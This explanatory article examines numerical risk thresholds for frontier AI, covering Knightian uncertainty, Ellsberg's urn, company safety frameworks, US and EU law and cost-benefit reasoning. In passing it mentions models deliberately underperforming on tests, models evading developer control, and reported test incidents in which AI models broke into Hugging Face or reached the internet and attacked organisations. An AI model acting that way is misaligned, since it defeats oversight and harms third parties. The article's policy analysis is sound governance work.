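# Numerical risk thresholds for frontier AI under Knightian uncertainty

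## Knightian uncertainty and what a risk threshold is

A numerical risk threshold for frontier AI is a limit on the estimated probability that an AI model will cause a harm of stated severity, over a stated unit such as a year or a release. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Some AI companies, lawmakers and researchers favour such limits for catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic, an attack on critical infrastructure or the loss of human control over AI systems. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have used them for decades, drawing on long operating records and a good understanding of how the equipment fails. Frontier AI has no such record, and experts disagree widely about the odds. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty to which nobody can attach a well-founded probability. It raises the question of whether a limit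 on a probability is meaningful when nobody knows the probability.

### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight wanted to explain why businesses earn profits. Chance alone did not seem enough, because people who know the odds can group many cases together and turn losses into ordinary costs. For example, a steady share of champagne bottles burst during production, so the producer treats the breakage as a fixed cost and passes it on to the buyer. Similarly, the owner of one building cannot say whether it will burn, but an insurer covering thousands of buildings can predict the total loss and charge each owner a premium.

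Knight distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. Anyone can calculate the chance of rolling a six with a perfect die without throwing it. The chance that a building will burn can't be calculated from general principles, but an actuary can count how many similar buildings have burned. Knight called the third kind "estimates" and gave the example of a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer measures what he can, but has to form a judgment because the decision is nearly unique and there is no group of similar cases to count. Knight used "risk" for the first two kinds and "uncertainty" for the third.

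The boundary between risk and uncertainty is not sharp. Knight saw "all gradations" between a uniform group of insured lives and a wholly unique judgment. He accepted that a manufacturer will still estimate the chance of success, but thought it misleading to treat this figure as an objective probability. He also conceded that for a single, isolated decision, it makes no difference to conduct whether the odds are measurable. Known odds are valuable because they allow cases to be grouped, which requires many cases and a pool that survives its losses. Both may be missing for a catastrophe on the scale that AI thresholds address.

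The British economist John Maynard Keynes published a similar view in the same year, arguing that many probabilities have no numerical value and that some cannot even be ranked against each other. The best-known statement of this view is in *The General Theory of Employment* (Keynes, 1937), which contrasts roulette, life expectancy and the weather, all at most moderately uncertain, with the prospect of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years. He wrote of the war and the copper price, "We simply do not know." He added that people must act anyway, so they behave as if they had multiplied each advantage and disadvantage by its proper probability.

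### The betting view and Ellsberg's urn

Other theorists argued that such uncertainty can be measured. The philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in 1926 that a degree of belief is the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it, so a belief of strength 1/3 would lead to a bet at odds of 2 to 1. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the same idea independently, and the statistician Leonard Savage gave it its standard form in 1954. If a person can stake a prize on either of two events, their choice shows which one they think is more likely. Enough such choices, if consistent, determine a numerical degree of belief for every event, however unusual.

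Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it stays dry, has paid $1.20 for a certain dollar. Savage's axioms rule out this kind of inconsistency. One of them, the sure-thing principle, requires that a choice between two bets not depend on outcomes for which both pay the same. On this view, Knight's category of unmeasurable uncertainty is nearly empty. A company that releases a model has in effect placed a bet, and an observer who saw enough of its other choices could infer the probability of catastrophe it acted on.

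Keynes had already objected that betting prices prove less than this. In August 1912, underwriters at Lloyd's of London quoted 60 per cent to insure against Woodrow Wilson winning the American presidency, 30 per cent against William Taft and 20 per cent against Theodore Roosevelt. The figures add up to 110 per cent, so a broker who sold equal amounts of all three was certain of a profit, whatever the real chances were and whether or not anyone had a reasoned estimate of them.

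In 1961, the American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg posed a sharper challenge in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, which described choices that no assignment of probabilities can explain. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player betting on one ball drawn at random chooses between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) | Chance of winning |
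|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | exactly 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | exactly 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. If such a person assigns probabilities *r*, *b* and *y* to red, black and yellow, preferring I to II means that *r* > *b*. Preferring IV to III means that *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, so *b* > *r*. These inequalities contradict each other, whatever the size of the prize. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because III and IV differ from I and II only in that both also pay $100 on yellow. The common preference makes sense because, in each pair, people choose the bet whose odds they know (see the last column).

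Ellsberg presented these choices to economists and statisticians as thought experiments and gave them time to reconsider. Some, including Paul Samuelson, followed the axioms. Others violated them and, on reflection, still wanted to, including Savage when Ellsberg last asked him. Laboratory studies from the 1960s onward found the same pattern often enough that it is hard to attribute to carelessness.

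Decision theorists still disagree about whether this pattern is reasonable. The American decision theorist Howard Raiffa argued against it by imagining two coin tosses. The first gives the player bet I on heads and bet IV on tails, and the second gives bet II on heads and bet III on tails. Someone who prefers I to II and IV to III should presumably prefer the first toss. Yet whichever colour is drawn from the urn, both tosses give exactly a one-half chance of $100, so the two offers are identical. Ellsberg answered that the coin changes the problem. His answer has some merit, because the toss cancels the effect of the unknown proportion that troubled the player.

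Ellsberg called the missing factor "ambiguity", which depends on the amount, reliability and agreement of the information behind a probability. It tends to be high when evidence is scarce or conflicting, or when people's expectations differ widely. The player in the urn game knows that the chance of black lies between 0 and 2/3. A range describes this partial knowledge better than any single number, and formal rules exist for reasoning with ranges.

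Even if Raiffa was right, the betting view is of limited use for setting thresholds, because Savage's axioms allow two people who are each consistent to disagree. In an invented example, releasing a model brings 1 unit of benefit, a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, and experts put the probability of catastrophe anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. The most optimistic expert expects a loss of 0.01 units and would release the model, while the most pessimistic expects a loss of 10 units and would not. Both decisions are consistent with the axioms.

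### Three grades of uncertainty

The urn involves two grades of uncertainty. The player has *known odds* for the red balls, roughly as an insurer does for house fires. For the black and yellow balls, the player has *known outcomes with unknown odds*, the category in which Keynes put the European war. In both cases the player can at least list what might happen.

*Unawareness* is the deeper case, in which some possible outcomes are not on the list, as if the urn might also hold something other than a ball. Knight touched on it in a passing remark about events so revolutionary and unexpected that one can hardly call them errors of judgment. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that frontier AI belongs here, and that its risks therefore go beyond Knightian uncertainty as usually understood. They contrast it with drug regulation, where a regulator may not know how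 often a new medicine will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like, how to detect it and what it costs. Advanced AI may cause harms that nobody has yet described.

Unawareness distorts a probability estimate in a way that more data about the known risks will not correct. An analyst who adds up the chances of five ways a model could cause a disaster implicitly gives every other way a chance of zero. Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophic events into those that nobody has imagined, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that have already happened. They propose teams of scenario writers to move events out of the first group. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. A government programme has had them estimate their losses from a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta. Such work can lengthen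 the list of known risks, but it doesn't show when the list is complete.

A single AI model can present all three grades of uncertainty at once. A developer can count how often the model makes a routine error. The developer can also describe how a terrorist might use the model to help build a biological weapon, but not know how likely this is. And there may be harms that no one has thought of.

### The parts of a threshold

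*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk thresholds as limits on how much *estimated* risk is acceptable. Nobody can compare a limit with the true risk, so an assessor estimates the probability and severity of harm and compares that estimate with the limit. A usable threshold has to specify six things.

The *harm* is an outcome that must not happen, with a minimum severity such as a number of deaths or a sum of economic damage. The *probability* is the number people usually quote. Some thresholds pair one harm with one probability. Koessler and colleagues find that several pairs are more common, so that a regulator can tolerate small accidents more often than large ones.

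The *unit of exposure* is the period or activity over which a probability is measured, and a limit without one is ambiguous. American aviation guidance, for instance, sets a limit of one in a billion *per flight-hour* for failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. Suppose an AI company accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per release. If it makes ten releases a year, and the chances are independent, it accepts about a 1 in 1,000 chance per year. Ten such companies, each within its limit, together accept about a 1 in 100 chance per year.

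The *scope* is the set of risks that count toward the limit. A limit might cover one model or everything a company does, and it might cover only deliberate misuse or accidents as well. It might apply to the total risk or only to the risk a model adds. Koessler and colleagues give a template for limiting added risk, in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not increase by more than a given number of percentage points. To apply it, an assessor has to estimate how much damage the criminals would do without the system.

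The *assessor* is whoever produces the estimate, which could be the developer, a regulator or an outside body. The choice matters because a limit gives a developer a reason to estimate low, which Koessler and colleagues list as an objection to risk thresholds. Finally, the *consequence* is what happens when the estimate exceeds the limit. In many industries, the company then adds safety measures and estimates again. A stricter rule would forbid the release, and a weaker one would only require the company to take the result into account.

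### Four types of threshold

Several kinds of line go by the name "threshold" in AI policy, and only one of them contains a probability of harm.

A *risk threshold* limits the estimated probability of a harm of stated severity, as the aviation figure does. A *severity threshold* defines how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic, such as "an event that kills more than 1,000 people". A company could respect a severity threshold while accepting any probability of such an event, so it is not a risk threshold even though it contains a number.

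A *capability threshold* is a level of ability that triggers further safeguards when a model reaches it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. Testers can check a model for that ability without estimating how many people would use it to kill. A *compute threshold* is a set amount of calculation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Developers can easily measure compute and even forecast it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger because better methods can make a smaller model more capable.

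The four kinds of threshold differ in how closely they relate to what people care about and in how well anyone can measure them. Risk thresholds are closest to the harm itself and the hardest to apply. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies use them mainly to set capability thresholds, and rely on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

### Three tests of "meaningful"

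People who call a numerical limit meaningless may have different complaints in mind, and a limit can survive one of them and fail another.

One complaint concerns whether evidence could count against a risk limit. For example, 200 sixes in 600 throws would be strong evidence against the claim that a die shows six at most one time in six. A limit on AI risk is testable if some possible finding, preferably one that arrives before the catastrophe, could show that the risk exceeds the limit.

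Another test is whether a limit changes what a company or regulator does, such as by delaying a release or paying for stronger safeguards. In the invented case above, a limit of 1 in 10,000 stops the release if the company uses the pessimistic expert's estimate and permits it if the company uses the optimist's. If the company could pick its expert after deciding what to release, the limit would never stop a release it wanted to make.

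The remaining test is whether *independent assessors can check* the comparison. They would need access to the developer's evidence and a method they could apply without the developer's help. Their estimates need not match exactly, but competent assessors working separately should usually agree on whether the limit has been exceeded. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum listed how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold as one of the open questions.

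## What AI companies and laws have committed to

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published a framework for managing catastrophic risks from their models. Neither these frameworks nor the frontier AI laws of California, New York and the European Union set a numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe. Most of these texts rely on capability thresholds. Some add a severity threshold, and in several the final decision depends on a qualitative term such as "acceptable". xAI sets numerical limits, but they apply to test scores.

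### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Google, which signed for its DeepMind laboratory, and the other four companies above. Each promised to set thresholds at which the severe risks from a model would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them.

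The signatories left open what a threshold should measure. A company could use capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people would use the model. A limit on the probability of catastrophe would have satisfied the agreement, but so did the other measures that the five companies chose. The signatories did agree that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold, which comes close to the testability that a meaningful limit needs. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged its own models, and the agreement carried no penalty.

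### Capabilities and test scores

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, rewritten in April 2025, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. These figures set a severity threshold, but what OpenAI must do depends on two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". Before releasing a model that reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development. OpenAI's leaders decide what is sufficient, on the advice of an internal safety group.

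The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, issued in September 2025, uses "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 defines its "risk thresholds" by how much a model would help someone carry out a catastrophic scenario. Meta will not release a model that gives significant help, and it will stop developing one that would uniquely make the scenario possible.

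xAI's framework of August 2025 has the most precise limits. To be fit for deployment, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. It must also lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that puts a model under pressure to contradict its own beliefs. Outsiders with access to the model and the questions could check both figures, so these limits do well on testability and independent checking.

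Neither figure is a probability of harm. To estimate the chance of an attack from a refusal rate, an assessor would also need to know how many people would try to misuse the model, how useful its answers would be and whether those people could act on them. Users can also try repeatedly. If a model answers 1 in 20 restricted queries and each attempt is independent, someone who rephrases a question 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, but the example shows that the limit of 1 in 20 is a poor guide to the danger.

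### Anthropic's change of wording

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) began with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic set capability thresholds and matched each to a set of safeguards, but it did not express "acceptable" as a probability. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it and apply the stronger safeguards.

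The thresholds became harder to apply as models improved. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported in its log of policy changes that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold of fully automating an entry-level researcher's work. But it added that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the old policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) explains that the company no longer promises to keep its own models' risk at an acceptable level whatever its competitors do, because the danger to society depends on all developers together. The policy keeps the capability thresholds, but for each one it now lists what Anthropic plans to do by itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following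 the industry recommendations unilaterally.

Under Anthropic's recommendations, developers should make a "strong argument" that a model is safe. For the less advanced of two thresholds on chemical and biological weapons, the argument must show that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This closely resembles Koessler and colleagues' template for limiting added risk, except that their template has a number where Anthropic has "significantly". If a model raised the yearly chance of such an attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, the chance would double but rise by only a tenth of a percentage point. Two assessors could agree on both figures and still disagree about whether the increase is significant.

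Anthropic says it takes this approach because AI is developing too fast for it to give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold, or on which safeguards will then be needed. An argument can use whatever evidence exists when it is made. Anthropic acknowledges that different parties may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

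Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 26 May 2026, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A month earlier, version 3.2 had allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, to request external reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic lists no limit on probability among the changes in either version. Version 3.1 contains some numbers, such as a doubling of the rate of AI progress, but like xAI's, they do not measure the chance of harm.

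### Severity thresholds in American law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law also lists the kinds of incident that count, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set and apply their own thresholds. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow that framework. The wording a company chooses for its framework can therefore become legally binding, although the law sets no maximum acceptable level of risk.

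New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's severity threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 people and would have banned releasing any model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor lowered the number to 50 and removed the ban. Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 also uses California's threshold.

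These figures set how bad an event must be, but not how likely. The words "foreseeable and material" presumably exclude some remote possibilities, but SB 53 does not specify the cut-off.

The definitions of catastrophe also differ greatly in scale. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", which is far more than 50 deaths. OpenAI's threshold is in the thousands. A probability limit would therefore mean little without a choice among these definitions, since a 1 in 10,000 chance of 50 deaths is very different from the same chance of human extinction.

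### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and other independent experts drafted its safety chapter for the European Commission. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, have to show compliance by other means.

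1. *Set the tiers.* The developer writes a framework that divides each risk into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The developer must confirm the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market.
2. *Identify the risks.* The developer lists the systemic risks and writes scenarios for each. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
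3. *Estimate each risk.* After testing the model and working through the scenarios, the developer estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate may be a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros. It may also be a phrase such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", or a single word such as "moderate".
4. *Decide whether the risk is acceptable.* The developer applies the tiers with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities, for later improvements to the model and for people getting around the safeguards.
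5. *Act on the result.* The developer may proceed only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again.
6. *Report.* The developer sends the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, a detailed justification of its decision. This must include the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

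Steps 3 and 4 are only loosely connected. The Code requires a risk estimate but not a risk threshold. Tiers must describe capabilities and "may additionally incorporate" estimates of risk, so a developer can define them without mentioning probability. The developer then only has to take its risk estimate into account when deciding. In the invented example, a developer could write "unlikely" to cover every probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, although the expected loss varies a thousandfold across that range.

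The reporting rules are more demanding. A developer has to state in advance what would undermine its case, and must update its report if any of those conditions occurs. Evidence can therefore count against the decision even when the estimate is in words. The AI Office also receives the evaluation results and samples of the model's outputs, which would help it check the developer's reasoning.

### Enforcement since August 2026

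The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

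The first major cases concern accidents during testing. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In October, the Commission sent both companies requests for information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the requests cover the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and how the companies have since changed their risk assessments.

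On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such failures, because it exempts research. The Commission could argue that the companies had assessed their risks badly, without having to prove that the probability of harm exceeded a limit.

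Independent checking remains weak. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil society groups and researchers pointed out that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results and other claims.

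The table compares the commitments, with the date or version of each text.

| Commitment | Type of line | What it measures | Consequence of crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Words ("intolerable") | Severe risks of each model, by a measure the company chooses | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot bring the risk back below the line |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Capability, plus "acceptable levels" | Abilities of each model | Stronger safeguards, or limits on deployment and training |
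| Anthropic, version 3.1 | Capability, plus a "strong argument" | Abilities and use of AI systems | Planned safeguards, with no automatic halt |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Capability and severity | Abilities of each model; thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Safeguards before release (High) or already during development (Critical) |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Capability | Abilities of each model | Review of a safety case before general release |
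| Meta, February 2025 | Capability | Help that a model gives towards a catastrophic scenario | No release, or a stop to development |
| xAI, August 2025 | Test score | Share of restricted queries answered (under 1 in 20); share of lies on MASK (under 1 in 2) | Model does not meet the criteria for deployment |
| EU *Code of Practice*, 2025 | Capability; probability optional | Each systemic risk of a model, and the overall risk | Withholding, restriction or recall as needed, then safeguards and a new assessment |
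| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Severity | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident | None set by the line itself; it defines which risks a developer's framework must address |

### The case against frameworks without probabilities

Some critics regard the absence of probabilities as a serious fault. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed frameworks from all five companies, dating from December 2023 to March 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published the essay as the authors' personal opinion. The three argue that a framework should help to estimate the chance that a company fails to anticipate, detect or contain a dangerous capability, as well as the risk that remains after all safeguards.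 They found no provision for such estimates in any of the five.

Much of the critics' case is that a model may be capable of more than tests show, because later users may find ways to get more out of it and the model might deliberately underperform. Yet Anthropic wrote that its basic safeguards were "appropriate for all of our current models", where the critics would have added "we believe". Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 new models have a dangerous capability, and that tests miss it in one in ten of those models and never raise a false alarm. Then 820 models pass, and a framework that treats a pass as proof of safety overlooks the 20 of them, about 1 in 41, that have the capability.

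Collman and colleagues also object that the companies list the dangers they can foresee and pay too little attention to the rest. Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the capability well enough, but it also promised to make a compelling case that no threat it had not evaluated posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues argue that a company could justify the omission by showing that the risk from persuasion was below some percentage, but not by saying that it did not understand the risk. This is a strong objection, because a company that does not understand a risk has not shown that the risk is small.

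They want a process that produces well-calibrated probabilities for both known and unknown dangers, and a statement of how much remaining risk the company would accept, but they don't insist that the framework itself contain figures. They think even a guessed number is useful because outsiders can then criticise it. They point to NASA, which they say frequently publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would stop.

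The companies say they avoid numbers because of the quality of the evidence. Meta wrote in its 2025 framework that the science of evaluation was not robust enough to definitively quantify how risky a system is. Anthropic similarly says that it cannot specify the decisive evaluations far in advance. These are good reasons to distrust an estimate of the risk, but they don't explain why a company cannot state how much risk it would accept. A company doesn't need to know the actual chance of catastrophe to say that it would accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per release.

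The critics' proposal also has a weakness, because nobody can directly check whether forecasts are well calibrated for catastrophes that have never happened. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time. Checking is even harder for dangers that nobody has thought of. Collman and colleagues suspect that the companies avoid numbers because honest ones would frighten investors and policymakers. That incentive is real, but they concede that they can only guess how much honest mistakes, habit and self-interest each contribute to the gaps.

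Later texts address some of the criticism. The European Code requires a safety margin that allows for capabilities that tests miss. Since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic has published reports that, in its words, "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But neither the Code nor Anthropic's policy gives a probability above which the risk would be unacceptable.

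## How an acceptable level of risk is chosen

A company that sets a limit on the probability of a catastrophe needs a reason to choose 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues looked at how regulators of aircraft, ships, rockets and nuclear plants had chosen their limits. Most regulators appear to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Some started from risks that people already accept, such as driving, and a few systematically weighed costs against benefits. Some regulators also tolerate less risk when an accident could kill more people.

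### Borrowing a limit

In *Responsible Scaling*, a 2024 brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues proposed that AI companies borrow their risk limits from other industries. From a 2016 survey of limits in several countries, they took the maximum tolerated frequency of accidents that kill 1,000 people or more. These limits ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year. Britain's safety regulator set the most lenient one in 1991 and later made it ten times stricter. The Czech Republic uses the strictest for hazardous facilities, many of which may be unable to meet it. Regulators often set a second limit, usually 100 times lower, below which they consider a risk "broadly acceptable".

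Anderson-Samways and colleagues tentatively suggested that a company choose a limit in this range for its most dangerous class of models, and a limit 100 times lower for the class below. These limits would apply to the risk before safeguards, so exceeding one would trigger stronger safeguards but not by itself forbid a release.

The highest limit is a million times the lowest, so a company could defend almost any limit by pointing to some industry that uses it. The limits also reflect what each industry offers and what its engineers can achieve. American nuclear regulators, for example, compared nuclear power with coal, a rival source of electricity, but frontier AI has no obvious rival to compare it with. An accident at a chemical plant mostly threatens the people nearby, whereas people all over the world can use an AI model or suffer from its misuse.

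Regulators agree more closely on limits for individual risk, and many allow an activity to impose at most a 1 in a million chance of death per year on any one person. Human extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying from it equals the chance that it happens. This limit would therefore also allow a 1 in a million chance of extinction per year. That is an expected 8,000 deaths a year, which shows that a limit on individual risk is poorly suited to disasters that strike everyone at once.

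### Weighing benefit against loss

Another way to set a limit is to compare the benefit of releasing a model, *B*, with the expected loss from a catastrophe. If the catastrophe has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. The release is worthwhile on average if *B* > *p* × *L*, or equivalently if *p* < *B*/*L*. This limit, *B*/*L*, is the *break-even probability*.

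In the invented example, *B* is 1 and *L* is 1,000, so the break-even probability is 1 in 1,000 (or 1 in 1,001 if a catastrophe also wiped out the benefit). The most optimistic expert's estimate of 1 in 100,000 is far below the break-even probability, and the most pessimistic expert's estimate of 1 in 100 is ten times higher than it. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would make sense if the loss were 10,000 times the benefit.

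The break-even probability also depends on what else the company could do. Suppose the original figures hold, but instead of never releasing the model, the company could delay it for a few months of extra safety work. The work would remove the risk, and the delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth. Releasing the model now would then gain only 0.1 units over waiting, so the company should accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the same limit as before.

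*B* and *L* are hard to determine. Maritime regulators worked out how much benefit should justify one death by looking at aviation, using company revenues to measure the benefit. Koessler and colleagues note that this would work badly for AI because revenues may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high or when harms cannot be expressed in money.

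Despite these serious problems, the formula is useful for examining a limit that someone has already proposed. A company that would accept a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe for some benefit is treating the catastrophe as at most 100 times as bad as the benefit is good. Outsiders can dispute that ratio without knowing the true probability.

### Stricter limits for larger disasters

If every death counts equally, a disaster that kills ten times as many people should be allowed a tenth of the probability. Some regulators lower the allowed probability even more steeply. The Dutch limit for nuclear accidents is inversely proportional to the square of the number of deaths. It allows a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year for accidents that kill 10 people, 1 in 10 million for those that kill 100, and 1 in a billion for those that kill 1,000.

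One argument for such a rule is that a society can recover from many small accidents but perhaps not from a single huge one. The argument against it is that a regulator might spend more to prevent 1,000 deaths in one accident than to prevent 1,000 deaths in separate accidents. The choice matters a great deal for AI because the possible death tolls vary so widely. The Dutch formula was not designed for human extinction, but applied to 8 billion deaths it would limit the annual probability to less than 1 in 10²², which no human activity could be shown to meet.

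### How much extinction risk to accept for growth

Economic reasoning can lead to the opposite extreme. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asked how much extinction risk would be worth taking for faster growth. In his simplest model, society decides how many years to use advanced AI. Each year raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent but brings a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies.

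Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a person's yearly consumption. A 1 per cent chance of losing that year is therefore as bad as losing 6 per cent of yearly consumption. This is less than the 10 per cent gain from using the AI, so society should start using it. As people grow richer, they value staying alive more relative to extra consumption. Society should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

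How soon they reach that point depends on a single parameter for risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing when γ = 1, but less than the one before when γ is higher.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of using the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
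| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Economists commonly use all three values of γ, yet the accepted risk falls from 1 in 3 to 1 in 50 across them. At γ = 2 or more, wellbeing has a ceiling. In Jones's figures for γ = 2, present wellbeing is six-sevenths of the maximum, so even infinite wealth would justify at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction.

The result is just as sensitive to how dangerous the technology is. If each year of use carries a 2 per cent chance of extinction, the cost is 12 per cent of consumption from the start. Society should then not use the AI at all, whichever of the three values it chooses. Jones describes both the 1 per cent and the 2 per cent as "completely made up".

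He finds one important exception to the caution at higher values of γ. If AI also cured diseases and lengthened lives, people would be accepting one risk of death to reduce another, and extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption. Society might then accept a large risk of extinction even at γ = 2 or 3. The model is too simple to supply a limit on risk, but it shows that two people who agree on every fact about AI could reasonably choose very different limits.

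### Adding up releases and developers

Under any method, the total risk that a limit allows depends on how often people take the risk. If each release has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, 100 releases a year carry about a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per year, and almost 10 per cent over ten years. Keeping the yearly chance to 1 in 10,000 would require a limit of 1 in a million per release.

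The calculation changes if the risks are not independent. Models that share a flaw may fail together, which makes the chance of at least one catastrophe lower than the sum suggests. But people might also combine two models to do something neither could do alone, and a limit on each model would not account for that danger.

The period that a risk limit covers also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit for AI could cover twelve months, in line with the business year, but point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years. An assessor who looked only one year ahead would leave out an attack that took longer to prepare.

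A developer also has to weigh different kinds of risk together, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies mostly assess each risk separately in their frameworks and often don't explain how to reach an overall judgment. Ten risks that are each just under a limit could add up to almost ten times that limit.

### Absolute and marginal risk

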